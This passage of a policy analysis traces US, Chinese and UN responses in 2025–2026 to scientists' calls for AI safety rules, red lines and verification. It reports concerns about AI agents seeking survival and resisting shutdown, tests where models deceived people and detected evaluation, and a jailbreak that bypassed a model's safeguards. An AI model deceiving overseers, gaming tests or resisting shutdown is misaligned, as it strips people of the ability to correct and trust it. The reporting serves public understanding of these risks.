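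The administration was willing to set one condition for developers. Under the plan, the government should buy large language models only from companies that ensure their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The government could also use its buying power to require safety evaluations, without new regulation of the wider market, but the White House did not propose this.

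### Red lines and the body to check them

The plan neither includes red lines nor argues against them. Like CAISI's task list, it covers some of the dangers in the scientists' Beijing statement. The scientists wanted governments to agree on limits, but the White House treated these dangers as risks for agencies to measure.

The American AI Action Plan has a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It lists the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the body that manages internet domain names. The White House complained that too many efforts in these bodies had promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct" with a cultural agenda it considered alien, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told American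 diplomats to use their position in these bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence".

The White House did say it supports cooperation on AI among "like-minded nations", but this is of little use to the signatories, whose red lines are supposed to hold everywhere. A body of America's allies could check only its own members, so China would have to belong to the body that verifies the red lines.

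Despite the hostility, the United States took part at working level in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, an adviser from the White House science office spoke there about adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment".

In the Action Plan, the White House recommended that agencies explore features that let advanced AI chips verify their own location, so that the chips don't end up in "countries of concern". If these features are reliable, they might also help inspectors check an agreement between states, which could serve the scientists' purpose. But the White House wanted them for enforcing export controls, which are meant to slow a rival down and do nothing to make the rival's AI safer.

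### Research and biosecurity

The plan's passage on research describes the problem much as an AI safety researcher might. The White House admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It recommended a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Control covers methods for keeping a system within limits even if it tries to get out of them. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to fool the system. The White House also wanted to make these fields a priority in the next national plan for AI research.

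The stated purpose was military. An unpredictable system is hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake", and the White House expected breakthroughs to let the country use AI "to [its] fullest potential" in such work. The scientists had a different purpose, but a method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its operators would be useful to both them and the military.

The research is still not quite what the signatories asked for. Interpretability and control mostly help people understand or restrain existing systems, whereas safe-by-design research looks for ways to build systems that need less restraint. The plan's section on "Secure-By-Design" AI has a similar name but is about protecting AI systems from outsiders, such as people who plant false data in the material a model learns from.

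Biosecurity relates to the Beijing red line against helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction, though it was not among the three Shanghai demands as IDAIS summarises them. The White House was stricter on biosecurity than on any other AI danger. It wanted every institution that receives federal research money to order synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify their customers. Agencies were to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The White House also said it was essential to work with allies so that other countries adopt such measures.

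So the administration accepted a compulsory safety rule for laboratories and their suppliers, with enforcement and an international aim, to address a danger that AI makes worse. Its opposition to compulsory safety assurance therefore seems specific to AI developers, whom it expected to win the race, and can't come from a dislike of all regulation.

### The Chinese plan three days later

Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference on 26 July. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reports that he warned countries to weigh the development of AI against its security risks and said they urgently needed a consensus. The newspaper contrasted this with Trump's "aggressive low-regulation strategy" of a few days earlier. Li's speech and Trump's strategy differed more in tone than in content, at least on the scientists' three demands.

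China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has 13 points, most of them about development, infrastructure, data and help for poorer countries. Point 10 deals with safety. The Chinese plan's status is less clear than the American plan's. Concordia AI points out that the conference issued it, rather than the central government directly, and that nobody has publicly identified the government bodies responsible for carrying it out. The White House, by contrast, named a lead agency for most of its recommendations.

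On safety assurance, the Chinese plan gets the same rating as the American one, "partly endorsed". It includes timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, oversight that varies with the level of risk, and information sharing about threats, but it doesn't require developers to do any of this. Elsewhere at the conference, a Chinese industry group released an updated set of safety commitments, which 22 companies had signed voluntarily.

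The red lines are missing from the Chinese plan too, but it partly endorses the international body. China wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and, as in Paris, supported the UN's planned scientific panel and Global Dialogue, neither of which is a verification body. When the panel presented its first report in July 2026, its co-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

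China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported on the same day that Li had also proposed a world AI cooperation organization. Chinese official media listed its aims as cooperation on innovation, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and coordinated governance. Only the last could cover red lines, and the announcement mentioned neither red lines nor inspections. The proposal's resemblance to the body that the signatories had just called for is therefore weak evidence that Beijing had adopted their idea. By the following summer, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish the organization, according to Tanner and colleagues.

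The Chinese plan also asks for more investment in research and development and for better "interpretability, transparency, and safety". Washington and Beijing had thus listed interpretability among their priorities within three days of each other, without any agreement between them.

China supported an international process far more than the United States did. The American plan is more specific about the dangers, because the Chinese plan refers only to misuse, risks and threats, without mentioning weapons or cyberattacks. The two plans conflict most sharply over standards. The White House listed the ITU among the bodies where it saw burdensome proposals or Chinese influence, while China named it first among the standards organisations whose role it wanted to support. Scientists who hoped to place a verification body inside an existing international institution would have run into this dispute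 immediately.

The Chinese text does include "controllability" among its aims, and Concordia AI, whose staff attended the opening, reports that Li said humanity should always control AI. Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who won a Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, spoke at the conference the same day, having just signed the Shanghai statement. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* quotes him as saying that AI agents will want to survive and gain more control, and that people will not easily be able to shut them down.

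Li and Hinton may not have meant the same thing. A year later, DigiChina's *Forum* identified Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 conference as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but found it unclear whether China's leaders shared AI safety researchers' concerns about alignment. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article on a Tsinghua University site, Dong (2025) describes scientists and policymakers from several countries nodding gravely at Hinton's speech, but considers the consensus more apparent than real.

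### Whom the scientists met

The scientists presented their statement in Shanghai to senior Chinese officials, whom IDAIS does not name. Concordia AI describes two further meetings that Hinton had with officials. Before the conference, he met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, together with Andrew Yao, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of Microsoft. During the conference, he met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Both officials supported safety in general terms, and neither official summary specifies which risks they discussed.

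IDAIS describes no such session with American officials. A session like that would be unlikely at a meeting in China, and the IDAIS account doesn't rule out separate briefings in Washington. Schmidt, who proposed AI red lines on stage at the conference, is a private citizen.

Access of this kind is easy to overrate. When the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials in Beijing in March 2024, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. The Chinese plan released sixteen months later contained no red lines. The officials may have just been polite, or they may have had no say over the plan.

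Some press coverage made the statement look more official than it was. The dialogue ended the day before the World AI Conference (WAIC) opened, but Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reported that the statement was drafted "during the WAIC". The article also described it as the first global call to keep AI under human control, though largely the same scientists had made similar calls since 2023. A reader could easily take the private statement for a product of the conference, which the Chinese premier had opened.

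### Where the demands had a match in Washington

By the end of July 2025, the US government shared the signatories' support for testing for weapons and cyber risks, and for research into how AI systems work and how to control them. It had not backed the legal duty for developers, the red lines or the international body to verify them that the signatories also wanted.

A government can do everything in the matched group alone, for its own defence and without restricting its own companies. That may make this match more durable than the 2023 one on compulsory reporting, which ended when Biden's order did.

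But the plan did not match the statement's demands that would let someone act on test results. It tasked CAISI with finding out whether a new model could help build a biological weapon. Even if the model could, the company that made it would still decide whether to release it.

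## The red lines call and the second International AI Safety Report

On 22 September 2025, two months after the White House published its plan, the scientists and other prominent people, some 200 in all, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines as world leaders arrived in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. The call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio's team published the second International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence and makes no demands.

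No government had asked for the red lines call, but governments had commissioned the safety report and nominated experts to advise on it, which is the closest thing AI safety scientists have to a mandate. The United States supported neither document, so its objection can't simply be that the scientists lacked a mandate, or that they demanded too much.

### Who signed the call and what they wanted

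Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. By the summer of 2026 it had more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state or ministers. Many of them had also signed IDAIS statements, among them Bengio, Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Mary Robinson. Others, such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, came from outside the field.

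Several signatories work for American AI developers, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, who is in charge of information security at Anthropic. More than 90 organisations signed too, including the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not, so Pachocki's signature evidently doesn't commit OpenAI.

The main list also includes some serving politicians, such as two members of the European Parliament, a vice-president of Italy's lower house and Taiwan's cyber ambassador. The only American listed as holding public office is Scott Wiener, a state senator who wrote AI safety legislation for California. Nobody on the list mentions a post in the US federal government.

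The signatories wanted an international agreement on red lines that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They did not specify the red lines. The organisers offered ten examples and left the choice to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Six of the examples are uses of AI:

- giving AI systems authority over the launch of nuclear weapons;
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
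- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- passing an AI system off as a human being;
- generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating children;
- manipulating large populations with systems that persuade better than human experts.

The other four concern what the systems themselves can do:

- disrupting critical infrastructure through cyberattacks;
- helping someone develop weapons of mass destruction;
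- copying or significantly improving themselves without human permission;
- continuing to run after people have lost control of them, because nobody can shut them down at once.

The second group is close to the scientists' Beijing statement of 2024. The first is much broader, which probably helped to attract signatures from people who care more about children or surveillance than about loss of control. But it also covers practices that governments use or want to use, which gives them more reasons to refuse.

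The United States had already accepted one of the ten red lines in 2024, when President Biden and China's leader agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The organisers also presented the American AI Action Plan as something to build on, because it supports an "evaluation ecosystem" on which governments could base thresholds. This is partly fair, since a red line is of little use without a test for whether a model has crossed it. However, the organisers also suggested that governments license advanced systems and require safety audits, with an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify compliance. The White House, by contrast, had let developers decide whether to release their models.

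### The Security Council debate

Two days after the launch, Bengio was one of two scientists who briefed the UN Security Council in a debate on AI. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, he warned that AI might surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still don't know how to make such systems reliably follow instructions. He told the council about the red lines call, which he had just signed. He also conceded that countries may not trust each other, so any agreement would have to be verifiable, and that researchers were still working on the verification technology.

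The other scientist was Yejin Choi of Stanford University. She asked governments to fund smaller AI models that more countries could afford, and systems that work in more languages. She didn't mention red lines or loss of control. Western scientists didn't speak as a single bloc at this meeting, since Choi, who works in the United States, had different priorities from the scientist who had signed the call.

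Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, then spoke for the United States. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* quotes him saying "we totally reject" any attempt by international organisations to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide. He also described "so-called existential risk", along with social equity and "climate catastrophism", as an ideological fixation that endangers progress.

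He spoke with a mandate, and he very clearly rejected the whole category of proposals that the red lines call belongs to, though he did not mention the call itself. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, and China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, didn't mention it either. Ma said that AI must remain under human control and Lammy praised Bengio's Safety Report, but neither backed a deadline for a general agreement on red lines.

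Axios also reported on AI Safety Connect, an event held alongside the General Assembly to encourage discussion of what red lines should look like. Policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India took part, as did people from the safety institutes of Canada, China and Singapore. No US official spoke. An organiser said there had been Americans at the group's events, but "not necessarily always government presence". Axios doesn't report whether the organisers had invited any American officials to speak, and officials decline many events for routine reasons, so the lack of a US speaker is much weaker evidence of the administration's position than the speech.

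The speech went further than the refusal in Paris. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance when they declined to sign the summit statement in February. As recently as August, the General Assembly had approved two new bodies without any country insisting on a vote: a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties. The United States stayed away when the UN launched the dialogue on 25 September.

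### What happened to the deadline

The signatories gave governments about fifteen months to reach an agreement. As of late November 2026 there was no sign of one, and the deadline will almost certainly pass without it. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was still asking for safeguards, to be in place by late 2027.

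How badly the campaign missed its target depends on which version of the target is used. In the call itself, the signatories asked for an agreement with enforcement mechanisms by the end of 2026. In their FAQ, the organisers described a much easier target, which could be met by the end of the year if someone initiated a General Assembly resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or if a group of willing countries announced talks on a treaty. A single country can introduce a draft resolution, so even a very late draft could meet the easier target, but it would be little evidence of what most states are prepared to accept.

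The record on autonomous weapons suggests that the full version was never realistic. Diplomats have discussed these weapons for longer than almost anything else on the organisers' list, and in September 2025 Guterres repeated his call for a legally binding ban by 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had unsuccessfully proposed starting negotiations on rules. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States, among others. Max Tegmark of MIT, who had signed the red lines call, complained that states had decided it was enough to talk about the issue for a fourteenth year.

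The organisers answer American opposition by pointing to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the nuclear ban treaty of 2017, which coalitions of smaller powers concluded although the largest military powers refused to join. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban or is bound by it. An AI treaty without the United States would similarly leave out the home country of most of the leading developers.

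The organisers' account of their progress is less reliable on American support. They list Vice President Vance, China's premier and Pope Francis among the political leaders who have backed binding international guardrails since the launch. Francis died five months before the launch. Vance argued against regulation in his Paris speech, and his government has since rejected global governance of AI outright. The list of governments at the campaign's workshops is more informative, and includes Britain, Canada, Japan, India, Brazil, Singapore and Denmark, but not the United States.

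### A report with government nominees and no recommendations

Unlike the red lines call, the International AI Safety Report was commissioned by governments, at the Bletchley summit, and they nominate most of its advisory panel. Britain also provides some of the support staff. The writers first send drafts to specialists, then a fuller draft to the panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers decide which comments to adopt.

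Bengio and colleagues state that the panel of nominees gave "technical feedback only", and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. According to a disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair or of the governments that supported it. So governments gave the scientists a mandate to carry out a task, but not to speak for governments. This is still more of a mandate than any signatory of the red lines call or an IDAIS statement has.

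The 2026 edition found that AI systems had continued to improve, especially at mathematics, coding and working without supervision, and that real-world evidence for several risks was growing. In 2025 several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

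Bengio's team made no specific policy recommendations. They described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. An administration that wanted to go slowly on regulation could have cited the warning about acting too early to support its position.

The team had also narrowed the report's scope. The first edition dealt with bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright as well as the more extreme dangers, and the second left these out. Two of them, bias and the environment, are close to what Kratsios had called ideological fixations. So the United States backed the edition that included them and declined to back the one that didn't. (The American backing of the first was largely inherited from Biden.)

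### What the United States did with the second edition

When the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it, though he said American officials had commented on earlier versions. He thought the report could do without American support but said that wider agreement was better.

The administration gave no public reason for not backing the report, and the Commerce Department, which the first edition had named, didn't respond to a request for comment. Officials may have disliked something in the final text, or they may have been applying a general policy. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, so refusing to back another international report would have been consistent with those decisions. The comments on the drafts suggest that somebody in the government thought the science was worth reading,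 but without knowing what the comments were, it is impossible to tell whether officials objected to a finding.

China is among the 29 countries that nominated someone to the panel, but the United States isn't. If the report is read as a sign of what governments jointly accept, it is no longer evidence of the US government's position.

Many American scientists still worked on the report. Nine of the 33 listed writers and seven of the 24 senior advisers, including Russell, gave an American university as their affiliation. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another senior adviser, Alondra Nelson, briefly ran the White House science office under Biden, a post Kratsios now holds.

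The report's contributors were also a more mixed group than the signatories of the red lines call. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, both work at Princeton and are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" and for doubting the more dramatic warnings about it. Their participation makes it harder to dismiss the report as the work of people who were already alarmed, but it made no visible difference to the administration.

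### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

On 12 February 2026, about a week after the report came out, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's own scientific panel, which is to publish an annual assessment of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost it 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it in voting no (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 of the 193 member states did not vote.

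Support for the panel was even broader than the vote suggests, because Ukraine supported it but objected to the Russian nominee, whom it accused of close links with the Russian state. AM 920 The Answer's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, alongside Russia and China.

The American representative objected on grounds of sovereignty. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She did not want the UN to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

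The complaint has some basis, even though the UN panel can't regulate anything, because campaigners did hope the science would lead to rules. The organisers of the red lines call had suggested that the panel publish a brief on which red lines were clear and verifiable, as groundwork for a treaty. A government determined to prevent the treaty might well try to stop the brief too.

Others were wary of the panel for different reasons. Britain's representative urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had still not shown how its independence was secured. These critics wanted a better panel. The American representative's objection to the panel "as currently constituted" could imply that she would accept a different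 one, but her argument about the UN's competence would apply to any panel the UN set up.

### Kratsios in Delhi

The next summit in the Bletchley series took place in New Delhi later that month, and the British government expected to present the Safety Report there. Kratsios led the American delegation. In his *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he repeated that "we totally reject global governance of AI" and did not mention the Safety Report.

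He was pleased that the summits had moved from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact", but suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic. He said too many international forums, such as the UN's Global Dialogue, kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought the world had abandoned for decades out of fear.

Kratsios argued that putting safety first in AI policy hinders competition, protects established companies, and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. The second argument has some merit, because a large company can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. However, a rule that applies only to the most powerful models would mostly burden the established companies, and the scientists had asked for this kind of rule at Ditchley and Shanghai.

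He proposed that governance "must be local", with each country adopting AI on its own terms, preferably American AI. He announced help with financing, a scheme to include other countries' companies in American AI exports, and a new branch of the Peace Corps to help install the technology. He also announced an initiative, which he wanted industry to lead, on standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). He accepted that some regulation is necessary to earn the public's trust, provided it deals with particular uses and sectors.

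AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) notes that he spoke before the leaders had issued their closing statement. The speech did not indicate whether the United States would sign it, because a government can reject global governance and still sign a voluntary text that requires nothing. It can also refuse such a text for reasons unrelated to safety, as the Paris summit showed.

### Is the objection only to the United Nations?

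Defenders of the administration can reply that it objects to the UN as a venue, not to the science. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* summarises Washington's position in September 2025 in roughly this way, saying that the UN is the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should keep control of their own policies. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account of the speech, takes its message to be that the UN will not dictate American policy.

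The reply is partly right. The American statement before the panel vote was mostly about the UN's mandate. The administration still deals with the UN on some matters, and at the same meeting the General Assembly appointed an American to one of the UN's oversight bodies without a vote. Kratsios did not dispute any particular finding of Bengio's team, either in New York or in Delhi, and in New York he acknowledged that misuse of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise international relations.

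But the Safety Report isn't a UN project. It came out of the Bletchley summit, its writers control the content, and British and Canadian institutes staff its secretariat. If the UN were the only problem, the United States would have had an ideal document to support. The Delhi summit wasn't a UN meeting either, and Kratsios delivered the same rejection there in almost the same words. The venue argument also fits badly with the Security Council debate, because the American representative later wanted the UN to return to tasks that included peace and security.

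The full text of Kratsios's remarks in Delhi includes objections that would apply in any venue. He complained about policy that focuses on "safety and speculative risks". This is a judgement about what deserves attention, but calling a risk speculative is also a claim about the evidence, and he offered no support for it. Bengio's team had distinguished risks that were already causing documented harm from others that were uncertain but could be severe.

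Kratsios came close to explaining both refusals when he said that a country could put its own people first without taking part in international schemes that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Backing a report that makes no recommendations is largely symbolic, and red lines with robust enforcement would limit what a country can decide for itself. On a strict reading, almost no multilateral agreement on AI could pass this test, because anything that makes an agreement enforceable also sacrifices some self-determination. He may have meant only that some efforts have one of these faults, but he didn't give an example of one that has neither.

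The first session of the Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, tested the venue argument in practice. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the session attracted more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries. Bengio spoke there as co-chair of the UN panel, and dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI* quotes him on "highly concerning" tests in which advanced models deceived people and recognised that they were being tested. The panel had warned in its report that AI could cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or when used by malicious people.

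The working-level American adviser who spoke in Geneva about adoption and growth came from Kratsios's office, even though Kratsios had five months earlier accused the forum of spreading fear. One adviser's appearance is thin evidence, but it suggests that the administration can tolerate a UN venue when it gives up nothing and can promote American AI. It is less willing to discuss extreme risks there, or to accept that the discussion should lead to common rules.

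In September 2026 Trump took the same position himself. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him telling the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He added that his government would watch the technology closely.

Neither he nor Kratsios ruled out agreements between individual governments. In New York in 2025 Kratsios had put his hopes in "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", and in Delhi he called AI an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy". He was thinking mainly of exports, but a president could discuss the dangers of AI directly with Beijing without contradicting either speech.

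## The London statement on AI-enabled attacks and Western security policy in 2026

In April 2026, two months after Kratsios complained in Delhi about "speculative risks", the IDAIS scientists met at the Royal Society in London and warned that AI was giving criminals and terrorists the means to mount attacks that once only states could carry out. The scientists had turned to a danger that Western security agencies already took seriously. Over the next seven months, the US government signed a joint warning about AI and cyberattacks, cut foreigners off from two of the most capable AI models for 18 days, and tightened its rules on buying synthetic DNA.

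Each of these acts resembles something the scientists had asked for, and they and their governments are now as close as they have been since January 2025. But each act also had causes of its own, and one act was under way a year before the meeting.

### What the scientists asked for

The signatories predicted that "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They used "non-state actors" to mean individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, and had in mind attacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies or power grids. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged, but that urgent action could keep it from harming society as a whole.

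The forecast's year ends in April 2027, and the forecast will be hard to score because "certain" capabilities could mean almost any capabilities. In *Five Eyes on AIs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya is more cautious and expects the most advanced AI-enabled operations to stay with capable states, while most other groups use commercial or open-source tools to improve what they already do. Both forecasts could be right if criminals acquire abilities that states had a few years ago and states move on to better ones.

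The scientists expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. According to the English text published by Tsinghua AIR, controlled studies had found that people write better virology protocols with help from AI models than with the internet alone. By mid-2025 the models could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. This evidence falls far short of showing that a novice could make a pathogen, and the signatories claimed only that AI "may soon" let far more people attempt it.

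Their main demands were:

- States, "the US and China in particular", should recognise the spread of these capabilities as a common threat and commit to preventing attacks.
- Governments and developers should agree on thresholds of cyber capability. A model above them would have to go through testing before release, and its developer would have to delay the release if necessary.
- Developers should give vetted defenders early access to the most capable models, so that they can repair weaknesses first, and should restrict everyone else's access through measures such as identity checks.
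- Each leading AI country should be able to evaluate models for cyber and biological dangers itself.
- Governments should harden critical infrastructure and share information about threats across borders.
- Governments should coordinate on "comprehensive and mandatory" screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

The London statement called for the thresholds to be written into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". It did not define "compact", which could mean a treaty, a set of national laws or a contract between governments and companies. The official Chinese translation uses a term close to "legal contract", which doesn't settle which one was meant.

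The London statement omits the global red lines and the verification body proposed in the Shanghai statement, which opened by discussing AI systems that deceive their makers.

Others had raised the alarm about cyberattacks earlier that month. On 7 April Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, as Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. On 15 April, two days before the scientists met, two British ministers gave nearly the same warning as the scientists in an open letter to business leaders, which the blog Avian Flu Diary (2026) reproduces. The ministers wrote that the most serious attacks had long relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that this was now shifting. Scientists and ministers were probably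 reacting to the same models, which would explain most of the resemblance without either having persuaded the other.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), which called on leaders everywhere to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, which share intelligence with one another. Two of the six signatories were American: David Imbordino of the National Security Agency (NSA) and Nick Andersen, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They signed under their official titles, so they had a mandate, which no Western scientist at IDAIS had.

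The signatories agreed with the scientists that the problem was urgent ("The timeline is not years, it is months") and that AI would lower the barriers for malicious actors. Two American officials signed this alarmed international statement about AI four months after Kratsios's speech in Delhi, so the administration evidently makes exceptions to its general dislike of such statements.

What they asked for was very different. The agencies addressed company boards and executives, and gave them five practical steps:

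- expose fewer systems to the outside;
- install security updates faster;
- deal with old systems that no longer get support;
- limit who can access critical systems;
- rehearse the response to an attack.

They admitted that these steps "are not new". They also said products should be secure by design and appealed to vendors to act, but set no specific task for AI developers, such as testing models before release. They did not mention biology, China or loss of control. The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* quotes the Financial Times' complaint that the text left unclear "what western governments themselves are doing to make their countries safer". Two days later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call to organisations in Canada.

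The warning meets the scientists' demand that states recognise the threat, but only among five allies that already work together. It also partly matches their demand to protect critical infrastructure, but the scientists wanted governments to do the urgent work, while the agencies mostly told companies to do it.

The agencies were also less interested in criminals than the scientists were. Three days after the London meeting, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and one of the six signatories, had warned of attacks linked to hostile states, according to Reuters' *UK must brace for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says* (2026), whereas the scientists had written about people acting without a state's backing.

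### The order on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world. The law firm Spencer Fane explains in *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

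The trigger was a jailbreak in which researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

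On its face, the order was the closest any Western government came in 2026 to the scientists' demand for delayed release. The government held back a model because of its cyber abilities and threatened criminal penalties instead of relying on voluntary compliance.

According to Reuters' account of Lutnick's letter, carried by Dawn, officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. The scientists had recommended checking who users are to keep out malicious people, but Lutnick's order restricted access by nationality. As written, it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while barring the security staff of a British hospital. Such a rule makes more sense for denying technology to rivals than for preventing crime.

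Lutnick's restriction was oddly broad, even as a way of denying technology to rivals. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet he restricted all foreign nationals. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the concern had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

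The procedure also lacked the thresholds, agreed in advance, that the scientists had asked for. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. If that is right, officials reversed themselves within days, with no published standard for either decision. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Members of Congress had already requested the order's legal and factual basis in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Export control experts doubted that the law covered the case, because customers use these models remotely and receive no copy. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court over the order.

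Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted governments to do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On this point, the company's position was closer to the scientists' than to the Commerce Department's.

Politics may have played a part. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. But that dispute can't be the whole explanation, because the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*.

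The US government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, around 100 of them according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). This arrangement was much like the access scheme the scientists had described, in which vetted defenders get access first, except that it included only American ones. It lasted four days, until Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June.

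In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and future ones. The terms come from Lutnick's second letter, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. The government thus gained some say over one company's future releases. This arrangement resembles the testing the scientists wanted, but it rests on negotiation rather than the legal compact they wanted. Sam Altman of OpenAI didn't mind extensive safety testing, but objected to "the government picking the customers".

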